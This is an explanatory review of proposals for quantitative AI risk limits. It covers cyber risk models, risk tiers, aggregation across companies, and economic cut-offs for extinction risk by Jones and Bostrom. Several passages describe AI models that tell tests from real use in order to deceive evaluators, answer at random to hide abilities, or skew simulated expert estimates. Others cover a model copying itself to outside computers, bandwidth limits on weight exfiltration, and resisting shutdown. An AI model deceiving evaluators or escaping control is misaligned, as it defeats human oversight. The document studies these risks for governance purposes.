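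The risk models also have no key control indicator. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, either because they have defeated its safeguards or because they have a modified copy of a model whose files are public. The researchers left safeguards out because determined users could still get around them, but they note that a factor for the chance of gaining access would be easy to add. Until someone estimates that factor, a developer can use the risk models to connect a test score to harm, but not to work out how good its safeguards must be. The risk models also hold defences constant, although defenders can use AI too.

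SaferAI staff took part in a review of such methods, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. The review warned that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because each covers only a few of a very large number of scenarios. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a limit, but not that it has complied.

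The workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would help while the data are so poor. Most models treat their inputs as independent, yet an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5% for the whole attack, but the correct figure is 36.5%. SaferAI's cyber models partly address this by asking experts to assume that the previous step succeeded, but they do not capture other links, such as the one between the number of attacks and the damage each one does. A model with ten inputs has 45 possible pairwise links to estimate.

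*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes the main alternative to following individual attacks step by step. This approach models the factors that together determine whether a threat crosses a set level of risk, including the strength of defences. It also needs many estimates. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions requires a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations.

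Researchers are interested in simulated experts because risk models need so many estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that researchers cannot fill in models with hundreds of connected inputs one human panel at a time. Jackson and colleagues saw promise in simulated experts but worried about circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

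Checking the models against real attacks would help most. Ransomware is common enough to allow some checks, but incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attackers achieve without it. SaferAI has begun to extend its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which there is even less data. It is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

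### Asking experts for the total

One critic of SaferAI's cyber models argued that it would be simpler, and give better estimates, to show cybersecurity experts a new AI model, describe in detail what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. The experts could allow for effects that the multiplication misses. For example, if AI doubles the profit from an attack, it may also attract twice as many attackers, and victims who start losing too much money will improve their defences. The critic also thought benchmark scores were a poor summary of what a new model can do.

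SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer. With a broad question, two experts might give different totals because they had imagined different attacks. The researchers also cited older studies in which dividing a question into parts improved people's estimates, and said that estimating each part shows where the risk comes from. They admitted that combining the parts might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. They had not compared the two approaches, but hoped to do so and to use direct estimates of the total to correct their models.

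The critic answered that experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree with how the model combines the parts, so their agreement on the narrow questions only hides the uncertainty. This seems right when the experts all have the same attack in mind, and SaferAI's reply is strongest when they are thinking of different attacks.

Other researchers have asked directly for estimates of total risk. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, respondents estimated the chance that self-spreading malware would cause at least $10 billion in damage in a single attack during 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put similar questions to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity.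 The median specialist estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Both samples were small, but the estimates take the same form as SaferAI's preferred limit, a yearly chance of harm of a stated size.

A direct estimate of the total risk would also be enough to calculate the required safeguards. In the infrastructure example, an expert who put the unprotected risk at 33% a year would arrive at the same 74%. Estimating each step separately helps later, when a developer has to decide which part of an attack to block and how to test whether the block works. A sensible regulator would probably ask for both estimates, and for an explanation if they differed widely.

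### Guarantees for the worst events

SaferAI researchers also argue against relying on probabilities alone to protect against the worst outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It finds that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, which establish that a particular unacceptable event cannot happen under stated conditions. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, works in a similar way.

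This kind of guarantee is valuable because it does not depend on an estimate of a tiny probability. In the infrastructure example, a tenfold error in the number of attempts changed the risk from 10% to 65%. A proof that an AI system cannot send commands to a power station would hold regardless of the number of attempts.

Touzet and colleagues explain why nobody can yet give such guarantees about the behaviour of advanced AI models. Developers produce a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do in a new situation. Good behaviour in a laboratory does not rule out bad behaviour elsewhere. Like Russell, Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

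Some guarantees can come from outside the model. If a model's files take up 1,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the building, copying the files over the network takes almost three years, whatever the model tries to do. This guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as that nobody carries a disk out of the building, but inspectors can check those more easily than an expert's guess. Misuse is harder to rule out this way, because the same answer about a virus can help a doctor or a terrorist, and a proof about the software cannot establish what the reader will do with that answer.

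Campos and colleagues had already made a similar point in the framework itself. They argued that once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm, tests of its abilities can no longer show that it is safe, and the developer needs positive evidence that it will not cause that harm. In early 2025, they found no method that could provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models. Their rule is that development must stop when a developer cannot reach the required level of control, so a developer would have to halt before building such a model unless other safeguards kept the risk below the limit.

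## Proposals that sort AI systems into tiers of risk

A single risk limit sorts AI systems into two groups, compliant and non-compliant. In the first half of 2025, several groups proposed finer divisions, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems, but most left out some of the numbers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives probabilities only as illustrations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) requires a limit on major harm but leaves its value blank. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes numeric bands for severity and likelihood but sets no line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes figures for what a model can do but uses x%, y% and z% as placeholders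 for harm.

### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a "gold standard" for risk tiers. Campos of SaferAI and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI were among the fifteen people who wrote the resulting memo, so its agreement with their earlier proposals is not independent support for those proposals.

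Caputo and colleagues would sort systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and attach safeguards to each tier in advance. If no safeguard can bring a system down to an acceptable level, the company should not deploy it. In their example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable. For a serious harm, a 1% chance might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They do not define a serious harm or say what period these chances cover. If a serious harm meant 1,000 deaths and the period were a year, a 1% chance would be 100 times the most permissive limit that IAPS found in other industries.

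The example also fits poorly with tiers based on expected harm. A single cut-off would separate the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones only if the serious harm were between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. If the insignificant harm cost $10,000, the serious one would cost less than $1 million. The percentages are probably arbitrary, and it would be misleading to quote the 1% as a limit that Oxford proposed.

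Caputo and colleagues recommend using numbers wherever the evidence allows. They think cyberattacks are a good place to start because past attacks provide a baseline, incident reports will record many new ones, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, since attackers can exploit weak systems first. For risks that are too uncertain to quantify, a company would write representative scenarios. The full scenario would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. For example, if the scenario is an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there, a system that steals a password in a test but cannot copy itself might go one tier lower. If scenarios don't work either, the company would sort systems by capabilities alone.

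This order is sensible, but it leaves some of the worst dangers to the weakest methods. Caputo and colleagues, for example, say the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate. The three methods also share no unit, so a system rated "dangerous" for its capabilities may carry far more or far less expected harm than one rated "dangerous" by calculation. A company that dislikes its calculated tier also has a reason to declare the risk unquantifiable, and the memo does not settle the criteria for deciding when a risk is unquantifiable.

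To allow for errors, each tier would have a safety buffer. If the cut-off were 1 in 1,000 and estimates could be ten times too low, a company would treat any estimate above 1 in 10,000 as exceeding the cut-off. The buffers would be larger in the higher tiers and where measurement is worse. Companies would repeat the sorting several times, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. A system can move up a tier without changing, for instance when someone publishes a new way to get past its safeguards.

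### A limit for governments to fill in

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it is in tier 1. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in late 2024, is in tier 2 because it is strong in both generality and intelligence. A version of o3 that could carry out long tasks without supervision would be in tier 3, which the institute equates with artificial general intelligence. Tier 4 is for systems that use more than a set amount of computing power, and the institute would prohibit them until countries agree to lift the cap.

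A tier 1 system needs a safety audit. For tier 2, the company must submit an assessment "bounding the risk of major harm below authorized levels", and national authorities must approve it. For tier 3, the company must supply a formal proof that the system meets its specification, including that people can control it and that it will never resist being turned off.

A company might persuade an authority that its tier 2 system has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing major harm, but a tier 3 system would need a proof, and no probability, however low, would be enough. As Touzet and colleagues explained, nobody can yet prove how large AI models will behave in this way, so the rule would ban tier 3 systems built with present methods. The institute expects AI to help by writing code together with proofs about it. Even then, a proof covers only what is in the specification. For example, a system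 proven never to resist being turned off could still do damage before anyone decides to turn it off.

The Future of Life Institute does not define major harm or suggest an authorised level. Its *Governance Framework Figure* (2023), published sixteen months earlier, used almost the same wording and also gave no number. The institute leaves the level to governments because in other industries a company supplies the evidence and a public body decides whether the product is safe enough. It also thinks that a limit AI companies set for themselves would not last, because they are in a race that rewards them for abandoning voluntary commitments.

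Raman and colleagues add a reason for each country to make its own choice. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. They also cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. These are good reasons for governments to have the final say, but a research group can still suggest a number.

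National limits would also only partly protect people. Suppose one country allows a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 and its neighbour allows up to 1 in a million. A company could offer a system with a risk of 1 in 100,000 in the first country but not in the second. If a user in the first country released a computer worm built with the system's help, the worm could still spread to the second.

The institute supports its tier 2 requirement by incorrectly claiming that American reactors are allowed only if government-appointed experts approve a company's study showing a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times higher, and meeting it is not a condition for a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) reports that its advisory committee recommended in 1996 making the benchmark a fundamental safety goal, which would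 have been unnecessary if every plant already had to meet it.

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), existing plants met the legal standard of adequate protection by complying with prescriptive, deterministic rules, which apply regardless of the calculated risk. Applicants with newer designs submit risk studies, and some of the calculated risks are below one in a million, but the licence does not depend on meeting that threshold. The institute may have been thinking of the abandoned one-in-a-million guideline for large releases of radioactive material.

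As with Russell's proposal, the nuclear precedent supports requiring companies to provide the evidence more than it supports a fixed threshold. Nuclear regulation has no one-in-a-million rule, so a national authority could not cite it as a precedent for adopting that figure for AI.

### Following a power failure through numeric bands

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, adapted the method engineers use to calculate the risk of reactors and spacecraft. An assessor describes a harmful scenario and places it in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. A grid converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

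The top likelihood band covers chances of 1 in 10 or more. Each of the next seven is ten times lower than the one before, down to a band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. The table shows the severity bands and the risk level of each at three of the nine likelihood bands.

| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Level if the chance is 1 in 10 or more | Level if it is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Level if it is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
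|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Severe | 700 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The severity bands get wider towards the top because Wisakanto and colleagues expect the effects of AI to cascade through society. They set the bands by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding the products. They also give matching bands for financial damage, and a death is valued at $10 million in the lowest three. The fourth band starts at $40 billion, but the same pattern would give $400 billion, so the figure may be a misprint.

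One of their hazards is a critical failure of the power grid caused with AI. To estimate its likelihood, an assessor divides the path to harm into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile group tries to use a model against a grid in a given year. Testers get past the model's safeguards in 30% of their attempts, which the assessor takes as the chance that the group does too. If it does, there is a 2% chance that the attack causes a blackout that kills 1,000 people:

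10% × 30% × 2% = 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700.

A death toll of 1,000 is in the "severe" band, so the risk level is 4. If better safeguards cut the testers' success rate from 30% to 3%, the chance falls to about 1 in 17,000 and the level drops to 3. The level also depends on the period the assessor chooses. Over five years instead of one, the original chance is roughly 1 in 330 and the level rises to 5. Two systems' risk levels are therefore comparable only if they cover the same length of time.

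The framework does not specify whether level 3, 4 or 5 is acceptable. The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes judging a system against "established thresholds", which have to come from elsewhere. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that their levels could help place systems in the tiers of the Oxford memo or the Future of Life Institute, but someone would still have to decide, for example, that "dangerous" begins at level 6.

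Broad bands suit rough estimates, but they group very different risks together. Over a one-year period, level 4 covers risks from 0.01 expected deaths to about 350. The scale also has no band for likelihoods between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. Russell's proposed limit on extinction risk runs from one in 100 million to one in a billion, so most of it falls in this gap. An assessor who put the yearly chance of extinction at one in a billion would have to choose between level 6 and level 0.

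Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart and that nobody can check such estimates against history. When assessors disagree, the team discusses why and then uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. The spreadsheet that guides assessors through the process was still an early test version when the researchers described it.

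### Why a test score is not a limit on harm

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to discrimination. They distinguish between detectable, substantial and severe increases in danger, and generally recommend setting the threshold at "substantial" to leave a margin of safety. They say they do not "explicitly draw red lines", although readers could easily mistake some of their figures for red lines.

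Raman and colleagues are confident that developers should not allow a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. Deception is hard to measure directly, so they based their limit on whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability it would need first. They propose treating the risk as intolerable if a model gets this right at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are the intended ones. A model that cannot tell the difference would be right about half the time. One that reaches 60% might be able to hide a dangerous ability during tests, so the developer should stop making it larger and handle it with serious caution.

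The 60% is a rate of correct answers. It does not give the probability of harm, the number of victims or a period of time. To estimate risk from the score, a developer would have to estimate how likely the model is to use what it knows to deceive, what the deception might conceal, and what damage could follow. A model that sorts invoices on a computer with no network connection and a model that runs a power grid could both score 65%, putting them equally far over the threshold, but the danger they pose would be very different.

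The score can also understate or overstate a model's awareness. Raman and colleagues point out that a model that recognises the test could deliberately answer at random, and would keep scoring 50% however aware it became. A model that only guesses has about a one in four chance of scoring 60% or more on a test with 20 questions, and about a 3% chance on a test with 100. Raman and colleagues call the numeric threshold preliminary and advise regulators to rely mainly on the threshold stated in words.

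They would like such thresholds combined with an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood. One of their examples is a model that speeds up AI research by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%". They gave no numbers because they found no agreed method for estimating the probabilities. Until there is one, a cautious capability threshold is a reasonable warning sign, since a developer can at least test for it, but the public cannot learn from it how much risk remains when a model is below the threshold.

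### Adding up the risk from many companies

Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, whereas most discussion of risk management is about one company at a time. Suppose ten companies each run three systems, and each system has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.3% a year. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit each system's yearly risk to about 1 in 300,000.

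In SaferAI's framework, Campos and colleagues describe a risk limit as a "budget" that a developer can divide among a model's abilities, for instance by allotting more of it to coding skills. Every developer has its own budget, so the total risk allowed grows with each new company. An AI regulator could instead set an overall limit and divide it among companies, as aviation regulators divided theirs among failure conditions. It would then have to decide whether a new company's share comes out of existing companies' shares, and whether a company with one widely used model gets as much as a company with five obscure ones.

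Adding up risk estimates for individual models can also give the wrong total. If criminals can choose among ten equally helpful models, the ten together may enable hardly more attacks than one would, and adding ten separate estimates counts the same attacks ten times. The sum can also be too low, because an attacker might use one model to find a flaw in a company's software and another to write a convincing email to its staff, in an attack that neither model could support alone. Raman and colleagues warn that tests of individual models can understate the risk for this reason.

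Older models also count toward the total. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one whose files it has published. Raman and colleagues therefore object to judging each open release only by how much riskier it is than the last, an approach they call a "slippery slope".

The same difficulty arises within a single assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among a system's scenarios, so that a low average does not hide the worst one. Thirty separate scenarios like the power failure above would together have a chance of about 1.8% a year, which corresponds to level 6, but the reported level would still be 4. A careful reader could notice this from the number of scenarios in each band, which the results include. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether other industries' methods for combining risks would work for frontier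 AI.

Caputo and colleagues want companies to use standard methods, so that governments can see how much risk each system contributes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes work towards a single quantitative limit, or a procedure for deriving one, that would let auditors compare companies. For misuse, the paper would separate the harm attackers would do without AI from the harm AI adds, and measure both as expected harm.

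A common limit for each company would still not cap total harm, but measuring harm as an expected value makes the total easier to calculate. Expected deaths from different systems can be added together even when the risks are linked, as long as nobody counts the same death twice. If an attacker gets help from three companies' models, a regulator needs a rule for dividing the deaths among the companies.

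## Limits derived from the benefits of AI

Limits copied from reactors or aircraft take little account of AI's possible benefits. Some economists and philosophers start from those benefits and ask how large a chance of extinction they would justify. Their answers are far higher than the limits on extinction described so far. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, gets results from about 2% to 95%, depending on how much people gain from extra wealth and whether AI also lengthens their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets 97% in his simplest calculation. Both use inputs meant to illustrate a method, and neither proposes his results as a limit.

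### The largest gamble worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a single choice. If society adopts advanced AI, there is a probability δ that everyone dies at once. Otherwise people become much richer. Let U be the total well-being that people can expect, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the largest acceptable risk is:

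cut-off = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI).

An AI system that doubled well-being would justify a risk of up to 50%, and one that raised it by a quarter would justify up to 20%.

To compare life with consumption, Jones values preventing one death at about $10 million, a standard figure in the United States. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, so each year of life is worth $250,000, about six times the average American's annual consumption.

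The cut-off then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If well-being today is 6, a tenfold rise in consumption brings it to 6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3, and the cut-off is:

1 − 6 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 28%.

Economists measure this loss of value by *relative risk aversion*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who gain less from extra wealth. If it is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise in consumption, and it never reaches 7. Even unlimited consumption would therefore justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If relative risk aversion is 3, the maximum is about 8%.

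These ceilings also depend on the value of a year of life. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts average consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000. With that figure, a year of life would be worth about 4.5 years of consumption, and the 14% ceiling would rise to 18%.

The calculation so far assumes that consumption would stay flat without AI. Jones assumes that it would grow by 2% a year, so people would get part of the gain without AI, which halves the ceiling from 14% to 7%. The table shows his cut-offs for AI that raises growth to 10% a year and for AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited.

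| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives matter most to people who gain little from more wealth. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year. If consumption stays flat, the future is worth 50 years of present well-being at the 1% death rate and 67 at the 0.5% rate. The longer lives alone would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, at any level of risk aversion.

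This assumes that only the dangerous kind of AI can lengthen lives. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that focusing on narrow AI, for example in medical research, might be one way to reduce the risk. If narrow systems halved the death rate without endangering anyone, the cut-off for the dangerous kind would fall from 26.5% to about 1.6% at a relative risk aversion of 3.

Jones also considers a risk that builds up for as long as society uses AI to speed up growth. In this model, society should continue while the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that ratio is 10, and a year of life is currently worth 6, so society should start. Under logarithmic utility, it would continue for 40 years, until consumption had risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk had reached 33%.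 With a relative risk aversion of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be only 5, and society should not start at all. Jones describes both yearly risks as made up. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the model cannot be used to decide whether to go ahead.

### Why the cut-offs are so far above Russell's limit

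The 28% cut-off is 28 million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Part of the gap comes from comparing a one-off risk with a yearly one. Over 50 years, Russell's limit adds up to one in 2 million, and the 28% cut-off is still 560,000 times that.

Most of the gap remains because Russell did not derive his limit from benefits. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a one in 100 million chance of death costs each person ten cents. Any AI worth more than ten cents a year to the average American would therefore justify a risk as high as Russell's limit. Someone who thinks his limit is about right must believe either that humanity's survival is worth far more than the sum of the individual lives, or that companies may not impose a larger risk however large the benefits.

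Jones's cut-offs also give little weight to future generations, since the whole future counts for about as much as 50 years of the present. Jones assumes that society must take the risk now or lose the benefits for good. The cut-offs apply to a single choice, so a company could not use 14% as a limit for every new model. Taking a 14% risk ten times would leave humanity about a one in five chance of survival. The benefits of taking further risks would also shrink as people grew richer. At a relative risk aversion of 2, once consumption had risen tenfold, even unlimited consumption would justify a further risk of only 1.4%.

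The benefits may also be smaller, or arrive later, than the cut-offs assume. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links hold back the rest. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. A gain of that size would justify a risk of about 1 in 300. Jones adds that the harms could arrive sooner than the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage.

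### Waiting for a lower risk

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while the risk is still falling, and that his calculations apply once it can fall no further. The option to wait can greatly lower the largest risk worth taking now. In the earlier example of a tenfold rise in consumption under logarithmic utility, suppose that the risk is 20% now but that ten years of research would reduce it to 5%. If future well-being is discounted by 2% a year, never adopting AI is worth 50 years of life at today's standard, adopting it now is worth 55, and waiting ten years is worth 63. The option to wait lowers the cut-off for adopting AI now from 28% to about 9%.

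Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, lets society pause before using AI. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice under some of the assumptions.

Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering risky surgery. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if:

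(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

Both figures compare launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom instead lets the risk fall over time, the risk worth taking often drops sharply. The table shows his results for an initial risk of 50%. They assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that each extra year matters somewhat less than the one before.

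| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | 50% |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

The acceptable risk in this model depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. Bostrom expects this research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development to less scrupulous groups or become permanent.

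Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the current rate is about 0.8%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. In his simplest version, with the risk falling by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 19%. At the current death rate, that threshold would be about 6%, although it would rise as today's population aged.

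### Spending to lower the risk

Spending money can lower the risk, as can taking more time. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much to spend to make it safer. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of economic output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

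The right amount to spend also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over the next decade, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other inputs, and the best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. These figures exclude benefits to future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the right amount, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

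In the model, the remaining 0.67% is the point at which more safety work stops being worthwhile, rather than a risk limit. The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") would require an operator to reduce the risk further.

If the initial risk were 0.1%, the best amount to spend on safety in Jones's main example would be zero, even though that risk is 10,000 times what Russell's limit allows over a decade. This result depends on every safety measure being expensive. If some cheap measures worked well, they would be worth paying for even at much lower risks.

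### Future generations

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that Jones had left out the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalued gambles that risk it. Jones gives little weight to one such argument, the loss of everyone who might live later, but he does test what happens when the future counts for more. The cut-off then falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too.

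He explains this with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and society does not discount the future. Doubling life expectancy would then permanently double the population, and someone who counts every life equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

Jones's reply holds only if the choice is between developing advanced AI now and never developing it. If the future lasts millions of years, delaying the longer lives AI could bring by a century would lose almost none of their total benefit, so a person who counts every future life should wait for any noticeable reduction in risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason.

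For future generations, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the one-off risk from launching AI. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's research reduces the AI risk by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity during the year. If other dangers pose a 1 in 1,000 risk each year and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, it is best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the only other dangers were natural ones, which Ord put at 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be best to wait until the AI risk was about 1 in 100,000, which is the total that Russell's limit would allow over a thousand years.

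Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. In the online discussion of it, he said that this was not his view all things considered, but that he thought it could be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that voters and governments care relatively little about people who might live in future millennia. A critic replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right, because many people now alive want humanity to continue after their deaths, and a count of their remaining years leaves out that wish.

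### People who have not agreed to the risk

Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, people cannot opt out of a risk of extinction. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that Bostrom's analysis gives the patient's preferences no role and leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it.

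Any single cut-off would also go against many people's preferences. At a relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of 14% for an average American, 29% for someone who consumes half as much and 7% for someone who consumes twice as much. Age matters too. If AI added 20 years to every life, a person with 10 years left could rationally accept a 67% risk, but a child with 80 years left could accept only 20%.

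Bostrom's main answer is that doing without AI is dangerous too. The 170,000 people who die each day did not agree to forgo treatments that AI might have discovered. If a successful launch would end all these deaths immediately, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

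This is a good argument against ignoring the benefits, but it does not give AI companies the right to choose the risk. As Jones points out, the companies would bear only part of the harm from a risk they impose on everyone. He describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to continue and thinks it may be safer than they are. He has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

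In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65, so his objection also concerns people now alive.

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones also concedes to the critics that this view could lead to lower cut-offs.

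### One in 10,000 for each model generation

A participant in an online discussion of pausing AI proposed a much stricter limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of GPT, OpenAI's series of models. The suggestion was informal and not based on a calculation. The participant also guessed that GPT-5, then unreleased, carried this same level of risk.

The main reason was that AI might reduce other threats to humanity. The participant cited Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which include a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ten model generations at the limit would add a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which AI would offset by removing the danger of nuclear war. Halving the danger from engineered pandemics would offset more than 160 generations. The participant would have accepted a higher limit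 if there were a concrete plan for such reductions, but expected AI to increase these dangers before reducing them. Curing ageing also seemed worth some risk.

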